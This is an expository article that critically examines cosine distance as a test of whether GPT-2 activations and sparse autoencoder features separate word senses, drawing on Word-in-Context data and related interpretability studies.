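# Cosine distance as a test of whether model activations and sparse dictionary features separate word senses

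## Word senses, activations and sparse dictionaries

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's internal states to try to break them into parts a person can understand. Whether people can understand the parts is hard to measure. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, introduced a test that uses words with several meanings. Researchers take two sentences that use a word such as "space" in different meanings and measure the cosine distance between the language model's two vectors for that word. They then do the same for the SAE's versions of the vectors, and read a larger distance as better separation of the meanings.

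### One word, two activations

Linguists call each separate meaning of a word a sense, and a word with several senses polysemous. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the example of "mouse", which can mean a rodent or a device for moving a cursor. "Space" is also polysemous. It means the region beyond the Earth in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and a gap in "The space between his teeth".

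Language software represents words as vectors (ordered lists of numbers). Older methods such as word2vec learn one fixed vector per word, so both uses of "space" share it. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, computes a new vector for every occurrence. The text is first split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token gets a starting vector from a lookup table. The starting vector for "space" is the same in both sentences, apart from information about its position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other tokens to each vector, and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After a few layers, the vector for "space" in the first sentence contains information from "astronauts" and "outer", and the two vectors for "space" are farther apart.

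An activation is the vector a model computes for one token at one layer. Minegishi and colleagues mainly studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model in which each activation has 768 numbers.

GPT-2 works from left to right, so each activation depends only on the token itself and the tokens before it. In "The space between his teeth", only "The" comes before "space", so the activation at "space" cannot contain any information about teeth. BERT, a Google model from 2018, is one of the bidirectional models that Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe in a later draft of their textbook, and it uses the words on both sides. Anyone who runs the test on GPT-2 has to repeat the word after its sentence, or find another way to take the word's activation once the sentence is complete.

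### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

A neuron is one number in the vector that a layer of a network computes, and it is called polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. The term is not a synonym of "polysemous", which describes words. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that such a neuron is active does little to explain the model, because too many different inputs could have activated it. A neuron or feature that responds to only one kind of input is called monosemantic.

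The leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained tiny networks to store five properties in two dimensions and then recover them. When the properties were always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the properties were absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, in directions that form a pentagon. These directions overlap, so reading one property also picks up a little of the others, but this interference causes limited error if the properties seldom occur together. Larger networks can store far more properties this way, because a space of *n* dimensions holds only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular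 ones grows exponentially with *n*. When there are more directions than neurons, some neurons must respond to several properties.

Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that two properties can lie along perpendicular directions at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Every neuron then responds to both properties without any superposition. Bricken and colleagues give another example, in which a model has one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive inputs, each of which calls for a different next token. The average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one input and about 0.7 if it fires for two. Training on next-token prediction can therefore favour a polysemantic neuron even where superposition is impossible.

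Polysemous words are a practical test of whether an SAE separates the meanings mixed together in polysemantic activations. Nobody has a list of the properties that a language model represents to check an SAE against, but dictionaries do list the senses of words. Minegishi and colleagues also suggest that polysemantic activations may arise naturally from polysemous words. If so, a method that untangles these activations should also separate the words' senses.

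Two earlier results encouraged the hope. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, studied fixed word vectors of the word2vec type. They argued, with a proof under a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector for "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have had as separate words:

v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(tie, clothing) + α₂ v(tie, drawn match) + …

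Each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. Arora and colleagues used sparse coding to recover the senses. This method reconstructs each word vector from a few directions in a shared set of about 2,000. For example, the clothing sense of "tie" shares a direction with "shoe" and "jacket".

In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to BERT's activations. One direction in their learned dictionary responded to the word "left". At the input layer, it was equally strong for all uses of the word. By layer 4, its strength alone nearly separated "left" as a verb from the other uses. A simple classifier using only this strength reached an F1 score (a balance of precision and recall) of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT fine-tuned to label parts of speech.

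Both results give weaker support than they first appear to. A fixed vector blends the senses of a word, so there are senses to separate, but the activation for one occurrence of "space" in a clear sentence should already lean towards one sense. Yun and colleagues scored a grammatical label on one well-chosen example, and such a label can miss a difference in sense. "Left" is a verb in both "he left the house" and "what was left of the storm", but its meaning differs. Word ambiguity can also account for only part of polysemanticity. No ambiguous word explains why a neuron responds to both Korean text and HTTP requests, so an SAE could separate every word sense and still leave much of the polysemanticity in place.

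### The sparse autoencoder

An SAE turns an activation into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the activation from that list. The first half, the encoder, computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Here x is the activation, W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, b_dec and b_enc are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets many of the results to zero. Each row of W_enc acts as a detector. The encoder subtracts the offset b_dec from the activation, multiplies what remains by each row to get one score per detector, adds b_enc, and applies σ. The output f(x) is the sparse code. The second half, the decoder, computes the reconstruction

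x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, and the decoder sums these directions, weighted by the sparse code. A feature is one entry of this learned dictionary, with its direction and its strength on each token. Researchers also use "feature" for the properties that a language model actually represents, and the two uses are easily confused. Shi and colleagues therefore call the SAE's entries "latents", since whether they match the model's own features has yet to be established.

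The dictionary is much larger than the activation. Minegishi and colleagues used 32 features per activation dimension by default, which gives 24,576 features for GPT-2 small's 768 numbers, and tried ratios from 8 to 128. With so many directions available, countless combinations would rebuild any given activation, and the training objective has to favour those that use few features. The standard loss is

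L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the feature strengths. A larger λ gives sparser codes and worse reconstructions. Training has to hold the length of each decoder direction fixed, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without making the codes sparser, by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening the directions to compensate.

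Researchers usually report L0, the number of features active on a token, averaged over many tokens. Because L0 is a count, gradient-based training can't optimize it directly, so it uses an L1 penalty instead. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a side effect called shrinkage, in which the penalty reduces the strengths of features that should be active as well as those that should not.

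Much of the later design work concerns σ, and three versions matter here:

- ReLU replaces every negative number with zero and leaves positive numbers alone.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest numbers on each token and sets the rest to zero, which controls L0 directly and removes the need for the L1 penalty.
- JumpReLU sets every number below a positive threshold to zero and leaves larger numbers unchanged; training can adjust the threshold.

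Training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active features. Researchers hope this will also produce features that each stand for one thing, but no term in the loss measures meaning. Minegishi and colleagues therefore wanted a test of meaning alongside the usual measures, reconstruction error and L0.

### Cosine distance

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. To compute it, multiply the vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the product of the two lengths:

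cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5. Their dot product is 12 + 12 = 24 and the product of their lengths is 25, so the cosine is 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. The distance ranges from 0, for vectors that point in the same direction, to 2, for vectors that point in opposite directions.

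| Vector compared with (3, 4) | Relation | Cosine | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 8) | same direction, twice as long | 1 | 0 |
| (4, 3) | about 16 degrees apart | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| (−4, 3) | perpendicular | 0 | 1 |
| (−3, −4) | opposite | −1 | 2 |

Cosine distance runs from 0 to 2 for vectors whose entries can be positive or negative, such as activations. Sparse codes usually have no negative entries, because ReLU and JumpReLU never output a negative number, and neither does TopK when a ReLU comes first. The dot product of two such codes cannot be negative, so their cosine is at least 0 and their distance runs only from 0 to 1.

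The cosine distance between two codes reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when they share no active features. For example, the codes (1, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 2) each have two active features and share one, so their cosine is 1/5 and their distance is 0.8. If a code has no active features, its length is zero and the distance is undefined.

### The Word-in-Context dataset

The test needs pairs of sentences that share a word, labeled by whether the word has the same meaning in both. *WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2018) introduced the Word-in-Context dataset, the usual source of such pairs. Each item has two short texts, a noun or verb that occurs in both, and a label. For example, a pair that uses "bed" for the bottom of a river and then for a place to sleep is labeled as different. Another pair is labeled as the same because "window" means a period of time in both texts.

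The sentences are usage examples from WordNet, a lexical database of English; VerbNet, a database of verbs; and the online dictionary Wiktionary. If one of these sources lists two examples under the same sense, the pair counts as "same", and otherwise as "different". The labels therefore depend on how lexicographers divide words into senses. The dataset has 5,428 pairs for training, 638 for development and 1,400 for testing.

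Those decisions can be very fine. WordNet lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", several of them close to "move fast". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados removed pairs whose two senses were immediate neighbours in WordNet's network or shared one of its 44 broad categories. They then asked people to label samples without a list of senses. The annotators matched the official label 57% of the time on a sample of the discarded pairs, not far above guessing, and 80.0% of the time on average on the final test set. The pruning clearly helped, but people still disagreed with about one in five of the remaining labels.

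Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados also tried cosine distance as a classifier. They chose a cut-off on the development pairs and labelled any pair with a greater distance "different". With BERT's activations, this gave 65.5% accuracy on the test set, where guessing gives 50%. Cosine distance between raw activations carries some information about sense, but much less than people get from reading the sentences.

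Some of the remaining error comes from the question itself. Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026), who include the dataset's two creators, argue in *WiC is Not WSD* that "same meaning?" has no definite answer until someone decides how finely to divide the senses. For example, "club" can refer to a sports club or to a club's governing body. Both are organised groups, and whether they count as one sense or two depends on the dictionary. Zhou and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 to 2025 on new pairs of the same type. When the prompt listed the candidate senses, average accuracy rose from 74.9% to 81.0% on coarse distinctions and from 67.7% to 71.9% on fine ones. The lists also give a model information about the word, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, so not all of the gain comes from settling how finely to divide the senses.

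For their SAE test, Minegishi and colleagues kept only the Word-in-Context pairs whose shared word is a single token in GPT-2 small. That left 1,112 pairs, half with different senses and half with the same sense. "Space" appears in both groups. Outer space and the space between the teeth form a different-sense pair, while the space between the teeth and "an open space in the jungle" form a same-sense pair, although these might well be separate senses in a more detailed English dictionary.

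## The measure and the experiment that introduced it

Minegishi and colleagues presented their test in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They use the name Polysemous Distinction for the cosine distance between the two vectors of a different-sense pair. The paper covers this measure in one short section and one figure. Most of the other results use scores based on the single strongest feature in each sparse code. The conference slide, *Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, does not include the distance.

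The distance is still worth examining because it supports the paper's broadest claim, that SAE features are more interpretable than the model's own activations. It also uses every feature in the code. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with a word's meaning, and suggest that future tests compare all the features instead.

### From two sentences to two distances

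Minegishi and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. Take a different-sense pair, such as the sentences about outer space and the space between the teeth.
2. After each sentence, add "The", the shared word and "means". The second text becomes "The space between his teeth. The space means".
3. Run GPT-2 small on both texts and record the activation at the last "space" in each.
4. Pass each activation through the SAE's encoder and keep the whole sparse code.
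5. Compute one cosine distance between the two activations and another between the two codes.

If a₁ and a₂ are the activations, and f(a₁) and f(a₂) are their codes, the two results are

activation distance = 1 − cos(a₁, a₂)

code distance = 1 − cos(f(a₁), f(a₂))

The formula does not compare an activation with a code, and it could not, because a code has far more entries than an activation. The paper's wording is a little confusing here, since it describes a distance "between these activations and SAE features", which could suggest such a comparison.

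Because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, only the activation at the repeated "space" can contain information from the whole sentence. The final "means" comes later and cannot affect it.

The repeated word and the "The" before it are the same in both texts, so any difference between the two activations must come from the earlier sentence or from the repeated word's later position in the longer text. The earlier sentence can change the activation through its topic and grammar as well as through the sense of "space".

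### The setting and the result

Minegishi and colleagues give the number of features and the L1 coefficient alongside the figure. The other settings in this table are the defaults for the whole paper.

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-2 small, with 768 numbers per activation |
| Layer | 4 of 12 |
| Function σ | ReLU |
| Features | 98,304, or 128 per activation dimension |
| L1 coefficient λ | 0.05 |
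| Training text | Sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset |
| Test pairs | 556 different-sense pairs |

The codes are probably less sparse than one would expect. Minegishi and colleagues list an L0 of 531 for an SAE with ReLU and 24,576 features, so the SAE used 531 active features to describe an activation of 768 numbers, which is a lot for a person to interpret. *Browse these SAE Features on Neuronpedia*, a post that accompanied a set of open SAEs for the same model, reports L0 values from 5 to 70, depending on the layer.

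Each of the 556 pairs gives one distance in each space, and Minegishi and colleagues plotted the two sets as overlapping histograms. The distances were small between activations and larger between codes. They concluded that the language model "struggles to differentiate between distinct meanings", and that the SAE "effectively disentangles different meanings" and so makes the model's internal representations of polysemous words more interpretable.

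The first conclusion can't be right as it stands. The encoder receives only the activation, and it always turns the same activation into the same code. If GPT-2's two activations for "space" contained no information about the difference in meaning, the two codes could not contain any either.

A weaker claim may still hold, namely that the difference in meaning is small compared with everything the two activations share, and that the SAE makes it easier to find. Even then, a result from layer 4 would not show that the whole model separates the senses poorly. In the same paper, one of the strongest-feature scores suggests that the senses separate better from about layer 6 onwards.

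Minegishi and colleagues offer a separate analysis of three words as evidence that features correspond to senses. They took the strongest feature for each sentence and applied the logit lens, a method that multiplies a direction in activation space by the model's output matrix to find which next tokens it makes more likely. When "space" meant outer space, the top seven tokens included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". When it meant the gap between the teeth, they included "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated", but also "shuttle". Given both lists, GPT-4 answered that the meanings were different.

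The results for the other two words are less convincing. One sentence with "ball" is about a dance, and its top tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which turn "ball" into "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon". Minegishi and colleagues link the fifth token, "park", to a social gathering, but it also completes "ballpark". The feature seems to have more to do with the letters of "ball" than with dancing. For "save", they interpret tokens such as "Cache" as a sign of saving data, but the sentence is about keeping family photographs in a drawer.

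The "space" example suggests that some features follow senses, but three chosen words cannot show how much of the distance across the 556 pairs comes from such features.

### Missing comparisons

Minegishi and colleagues don't report the average distance in either space, any measure of spread or a significance test, so readers have to estimate the gap from the figure. The histograms also don't show which activation distance belongs with which code distance. Suppose three pairs have activation distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The histograms would be identical whether the pairs' code distances were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 respectively or 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, but the SAE would preserve the model's ranking of the pairs in the first case and reverse it in the second.

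A more serious gap is the figure's lack of a histogram for same-sense pairs, although the dataset contains 556 of them. If the SAE separates words by meaning, "space" should have similar codes when it refers to the space between the teeth and to an open space in the jungle. If those codes are as far apart as the codes for different senses, the SAE has spread all the codes out regardless of meaning.

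The figure also lacks an untrained SAE and a random dictionary, which is a dictionary of random directions with the size and sparsity of a trained SAE. Either would help show how much of the larger distance comes from what the SAE learned and how much from turning 768 numbers into a much longer list of mostly zeros. The paper calculates how an SAE with random outputs would perform, but only on the strongest-feature scores.

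The test pairs also cause problems. *Wic data for SAE Eval*, the set of pairs that Minegishi and colleagues released, includes pairs labeled as different senses that few readers would distinguish. One pairs "They endured a torrent of inquiries" with "A torrent of abuse", and another pairs a feast to celebrate the harvest with a Thanksgiving feast. An SAE that represented meaning well might give these pairs small distances and score worse for it.

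Some words and sentences also recur across pairs. At least six different-sense pairs use "life", and the sentence about astronauts appears in more than one pair. The 556 distances are therefore not independent, and a significance test would have to account for that.

### Training on the test sentences

Researchers usually train SAEs on large samples of general text. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained theirs on sentences from the Word-in-Context dataset, which is also the source of the test pairs.

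The training sentences very probably included the sentences used in the test. In the development and test portions of their dataset, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados allowed no repeated sentences and no more than three pairs per word. The pairs that Minegishi and colleagues released break both rules, so many of them must come from the training portion, which is the obvious part to train an SAE on.

The training settings show roughly how often the SAE processed each sentence. Minegishi and colleagues used a batch size of 8,192 and 200,000 training steps. If the batch size counts activations, as it usually does for SAEs, training used

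8,192 × 200,000 ≈ 1.64 billion activations.

The full Word-in-Context dataset has 7,466 pairs, and so at most 14,932 different sentences, most of them short. At about ten tokens each, they contain roughly 150,000 tokens, so training on 1.64 billion activations went over each token about 11,000 times. If the average were twenty tokens, the figure would be about 5,500. Repeated sentences raise the figure because they reduce the number of distinct tokens.

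The Word-in-Context sentences provide very little text for training an SAE. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs trained on 5 million tokens recovered much of the performance of one trained on 500 million, as measured by reconstruction and several other tests, but learning the same individual features reliably took more data. The Word-in-Context sentences contain about a thirtieth as many tokens as the smaller of those training sets.

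So much repetition can favour features that fit individual sentences. Each decoder direction dᵢ has length 1, so the strengths fᵢ of the active features always add up to at least the length of the vector they build:

‖Σ fᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ Σ fᵢ

The two sides are equal when a single feature builds the whole vector. A feature that points exactly at one activation (after subtracting the decoder's offset) can therefore rebuild it with the lowest possible L1 penalty. Such a feature would be nearly useless on general text, where that exact activation would hardly ever recur, but here it could recur thousands of times. The dictionary also has room for many such features, since it has 98,304 features for 150,000 tokens, or about two for every three.

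An SAE that relied on these features would give almost any two sentences very different codes. "Space" between the teeth would lie far from outer space, but also far from "space" in the jungle, which has the same sense. A histogram of only different-sense pairs would make the SAE appear to separate word senses.

The SAE probably did not go that far. The smaller SAE's L0 of 531 suggests that activations still shared many features. The test also uses the activation at a repeated word, after text that the training sentences may not have included, so the SAE may never have processed that exact activation in training.

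*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024), which Minegishi and colleagues cite as the inspiration for their choice of training data, gives evidence of a milder form of the problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda trained SAEs on sentences from a single task, in which GPT-2 small has to work out which of two people receives something. One property of these sentences has only two possible values, depending on which name comes first, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features. Each feature was active on a small group of sentences, with little overlap between groups, and had no clear meaning.

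Overfitting does not fully explain this. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found that features learned with different random seeds and training sets resembled each other more than chance would predict. They also studied a toy model in which activations come from two round clusters. With enough features, a suitable randomly initialised SAE had a lower loss than an ideal SAE with one feature per cluster, for any L1 penalty and even with unlimited data. If the same happens with word senses, two sentences that share a sense can easily activate different features.

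Minegishi and colleagues also trained SAEs on RedPajama, a large collection of general text. Same-sense pairs shared their strongest feature more often in these SAEs than in SAEs trained on the Word-in-Context sentences. That fits the worry that training on the test sentences pushes them apart regardless of meaning. However, a shared strongest feature was a better sign of a shared sense in the SAEs trained on those sentences. The paper reports no cosine distances for the RedPajama SAEs. Measuring them for same-sense and different-sense pairs would be an easy way to check whether the worry is justified.

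### The argument in four premises

The experiment found that different-sense pairs lie farther apart as codes than as activations. Concluding from this that SAE features are more interpretable requires four premises. If any of them is false, the larger distance doesn't support the conclusion, although the conclusion might still be true.

1. The distance reflects the difference in meaning. The two texts also differ in topic, grammar and length, and these must not account for most of the distance.
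2. Distances in the two spaces can be compared. A distance of 0.6 between codes has to indicate more separation than a distance of 0.3 between activations, even though a code has 128 times as many entries, most of them zero and none of them negative.
3. Senses that lie farther apart are better disentangled. Disentanglement here means that each sense has its own feature, whereas the distance combines all the features into one number and does not identify any of them.
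4. Disentangled codes are more interpretable. People who study the model have to understand it better with the codes than with the activations.

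## Does the distance reflect meaning?

The first premise is that the distance between two uses of a word mainly reflects their difference in meaning, not differences in topic, grammar or length. Researchers test this by also measuring the distance between uses that share a sense.

### The same-sense control

The distance between same-sense uses, such as "the space between his teeth" and "an open space in the jungle", shows how far context alone can push two vectors apart. What the sense adds is the difference between two averages:

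sense gap = average distance of different-sense pairs − average distance of same-sense pairs

An SAE can move different-sense uses of a word further apart while narrowing the gap between different-sense and same-sense distances. In an invented example, different-sense pairs are 0.30 apart as activations and 0.70 apart as sparse codes, while same-sense pairs are 0.20 apart as activations and 0.65 apart as codes. Both distances more than double, but the same-sense distance grows slightly more, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05.

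*Exploring Layer-wise Representations of English and Chinese Homonymy in Pre-trained Language Models* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about language models without using an SAE. The distance between two senses of a word has to be compared with the distance between uses of a single sense. If both are as large as the distance between two random words, the model has not grouped the uses by sense, even though it seems to separate the two senses perfectly.

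### Context, position and word frequency

The control matters because context has a large effect. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older recurrent model. For words that occurred in at least five different contexts, he averaged the cosine similarity between each word's activations across those contexts. He then subtracted the average similarity between randomly chosen words, because activations in these models tend to point in similar directions whatever the input (anisotropy).

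Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest scores, meaning their activations varied more than those of most words. Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts, rather than its number of meanings, drives this variation. The example isn't perfect, since large dictionaries list many uses of "of", but few people would say that "the" changes meaning more than "bank" does.

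Wang and Zhang (2022), in *Lost in Context?*, compared uses of a word in the same sense, using sentences in which annotators had marked each word's sense. In BERT's last layer, two such uses had an average cosine similarity of 0.67, compared with 0.47 for random words. The average distance between them was therefore 0.33, even though both uses had the same sense label. Similarity was lower in long sentences and for words with many senses.

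Position also affected the distance in BERT, where words that opened their sentences had very similar activations even when their senses differed. Wang and Zhang used a cut-off on cosine similarity to classify Word-in-Context pairs and got 66.9% right overall, but only 53.5% when both target words came first. Putting quotation marks around each sentence moved the target word to second position without changing its meaning, and accuracy on these pairs rose to 61.9%. GPT-2 did not show this position bias. The SAE test avoids this bias by repeating the word at the end of the text, although the word's exact position still depends on the length of the sentence.

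How common a word is also influences the distance. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) estimated how often each word in the Word-in-Context training pairs appeared in BERT's training text. Two uses of a common word had lower cosine similarity than two uses of a rare word, whether or not the sense was the same. Frequency alone explained 13% of the variation in similarity among same-sense pairs and 14% among different-sense pairs. The effect remained after controlling for the number of senses in WordNet, the part of speech and whether the word had the same form in both sentences.

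The resulting errors are large. Zhou and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten equal groups by frequency and used a single cut-off to decide which pairs had the same meaning. In the group with the most common words, the dataset labels 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but the cut-off classified only 25% that way. They also collected ten activations for each of 39,621 words and found the smallest sphere containing each word's activations. More common words tended to need larger spheres, with a correlation of 0.62 between radius and log frequency. Ethayarajh's finding suggests this may be because common words appear in more varied contexts.

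Word frequency alone can't make codes look farther apart than activations, because the SAE test uses the same pairs in both spaces. But frequency could distort the same-sense control. If the same-sense pairs contained more common words, their distances would be too large and the sense gap too small. The safest design uses every word in both same-sense and different-sense pairs.

### Sentences that differ by one word

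Trott and Bergen (2021), in *RAW-C*, followed this design and also kept the sentences almost identical. They wrote four sentences for each of 112 ambiguous words, two for each sense:

- He saw a fruit bat.
- He saw a furry bat.
- He saw a wooden bat.
- He saw a baseball bat.

Each word gives two same-sense pairs and four different-sense pairs. In most pairs only one word changes, so the sentence's grammar and length and the target word's position stay the same.

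Trott and Bergen used BERT and ELMo to measure cosine distances between uses of the same word. Uses with the same sense were closer than uses with different senses by about 0.099, after allowing for differences between words, parts of speech and models. This shows that the distance depends on the sense, or at least on a cue to the sense. Part of the gap may come from similarity between the context words. In "fruit bat", "furry bat" and "wooden bat", for example, "fruit" may be more like "furry" than like "wooden", whatever "bat" means, and the study's design cannot remove that difference.

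The distances carried little information about how different a word's senses were. Some of the words were homonyms, which have unrelated meanings, such as "bat" for the animal and for the baseball bat. Others had related senses, such as "lamb" for the animal and for its meat. Trott and Bergen measured how much farther apart different-sense pairs were than same-sense pairs, and found no significant difference between the two groups of words.

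Seventy-seven participants rated how related two uses of a word were, from 0 (totally unrelated) to 4 (same meaning), and easily told the senses apart. The median rating was 4 for same-sense pairs, 2 for related senses and 0 for homonyms. BERT's distances correlated with the average ratings at −0.58, while a single participant's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.79 on average. Compared with the ratings, the distances overstated the difference between same-sense uses and understated the difference between homonyms. Changing "fruit" to "furry" moved the activation, though people mostly ignored the change.

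Rivière, Beatty-Martínez and Trott (2024), in *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words*, repeated the experiment with 102 Spanish nouns and looked at each layer separately. One of the nouns, "aceite" (oil), means cooking oil in two sentences and motor oil in two others. They found the same errors in all 12 models they tested. In BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, the distance separated same-sense from different-sense pairs best at layer 6 of 12. It predicted the human ratings best at layer 12, but barely improved after layer 7. A single layer, such as the layer 4 that Minegishi and colleagues used, may therefore misrepresent how well a model separates senses.

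The best layer also varies between models. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2024) found that the lower layers of Llama 2, a Meta model, carry more information about word meaning than the higher ones. Ma and colleagues compared 21 models on homonyms in English and Chinese, with ten sentences for each sense. They measured the angle between activations instead of the cosine and calculated how much closer same-sense uses were than different-sense uses. They also adjusted for the similarity of other words in the same sentences. These are some of the best layers for English:

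| Model | Parameters | Best layer | Sense gap in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 9 of 12 | 9.6 |
| BERT base | 110 million | 7 of 12 | 18.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3 large | 434 million | 12 of 24 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 6 of 32 | 16.9 |

Unlike GPT-2 and Llama, BERT and DeBERTa use the words on both sides of the target, which probably explains much of their advantage.

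Ma and colleagues also found that the models separated homonyms better when the senses were different parts of speech. "Fly," for example, is a noun when it means an insect and a verb when it means moving through the air. (The paper's conclusion states this finding backwards, but its analysis is clear.) Part of the distance between two senses can therefore come from grammar.

The closest figures for GPT-2 small at the layer used in the SAE test come from *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (Bihani and Rayz, 2021), which compared same-sense and different-sense uses in ordinary sentences with labelled senses. At layer 4, the cosine similarity of same-sense uses was only 0.05 higher, and the gap was between 0.01 and 0.07 in all layers. The gap in the SAE test may be larger, because that test repeats the word after its sentence, so GPT-2 has the whole context when it processes the repeated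 word. Even so, sense seems to account for a small part of the distance between GPT-2's activations, and a larger distance between codes could easily come from amplifying differences other than sense.

### The contribution of the word itself

Two uses of "space" share the word even when they differ in sense. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) measures how much similarity comes from the shared word and how much from a shared sense. The study was motivated by a common mistake in interpretability research. A neuron may look polysemantic simply because it responds to the word "bank" in both its financial and its riverside sense, and researchers may take this as evidence of superposition.

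They took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which annotators marked the WordNet sense of each word. They chose two clearly different senses for each word, with at least five sentences per sense, and built four kinds of pair:

| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" as a lender in both sentences | "bank" as a lender and as a riverside |
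| Different word | "bank" as a lender and a synonym | "bank" and an unrelated word |

Suitable synonyms were available for 251 of the words. For each pair, Ait Hou and Hwa recorded the values of the neurons in the small network inside each layer and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of values. GPT-2 small has 3,072 of these neurons per layer, and they are separate from the 768-number activations that the SAE test uses.

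In all nine models tested, from BERT with 110 million parameters to a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion, a shared word produced more similarity than a shared meaning. In the largest model, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa summarise the balance in one ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

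If a shared word adds *w* to the similarity, a shared meaning adds *m*, and the two effects are additive, then R = (w − m)/(w + m), so w/m = (1 + R)/(1 − R). At layer 4 of GPT-2 small, R was 0.446, so a shared word added about 2.6 times as much similarity as a shared meaning. The ratio was about 6.5 at the first layer and 1.8 at the last. These figures are rough because the two effects did not add up exactly. The discrepancy was below 0.04 in every model, but in the largest model the two effects differed by only 0.041.

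The importance of the word isn't surprising, since a transformer starts every use of "bank" from the same vector. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that later processing strengthens the effect, but their evidence for GPT-2 small is weak. R was 0.713 for the starting vectors, 0.735 at the first layer, and below both values from the second layer onwards. Context seems instead to gradually reduce a large initial effect.

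The ratio may overstate the role of the word for two other reasons. Synonyms rarely mean exactly the same thing, and GPT-2 often has to process a word before the model reaches the clue to the word's sense. But BERT can use the whole sentence, and a shared word still mattered more at every layer. Ait Hou and Hwa found the same pattern with 20 nouns in modern Wikipedia sentences.

### Sparse features that ignore the sense

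Ait Hou and Hwa then tested ready-made SAEs for GPT-2 small. They counted a feature as active for a word if it responded in more than 30% of the sentences for either sense. They called a feature sense-blind if it was active for both senses and its average strength differed between them by less than half the typical spread within a sense.

In dictionaries with about 32,000 features, between 18% and 32% of active features were sense-blind, depending on the layer. Dictionaries four times as large, with about 128,000 features, still had 22% to 33%. In SAEs for another model, Pythia-410M, the range was 19% to 36%.

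Ait Hou and Hwa treat these as word-form features, which respond to a word's spelling or token whatever its meaning, but their main example suggests that this is too simple. Feature 5132, at layer 8 of the smaller SAE, responded about equally to both senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. Its automatic label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", is clearly wrong. A feature that responds to hundreds of unrelated words can't represent the form of any one of them. It may represent something very general about the text, or nothing that a person would recognise.

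A sense-blind feature is therefore not always a word-form feature. A word-form feature must also respond to one word and not to others. Ait Hou and Hwa applied this test to neurons, selecting those that responded reliably to a particular word and much less to other words, without using sense labels. About 67% of these neurons were sense-blind, and only 0.1% clearly separated the senses. They report no such figure for SAE features, so the share of those that are word-form features could be well below 18%.

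Many of the remaining features could respond to a topic or a grammatical pattern that is more common with one sense than the other, rather than to the sense itself.

### Probing and ablation

Ait Hou and Hwa trained simple classifiers on different groups of GPT-2 neurons to test whether sense-blind neurons lack information about sense. Classifiers trained on neurons that strongly separated the senses told them apart with 91.1% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for random neurons and 41.9%, near chance, for sense-blind neurons. With all three groups, the classifiers identified the word itself about 85% of the time. The order of the sense accuracies is expected because Ait Hou and Hwa chose the groups by how well each neuron separated the senses.

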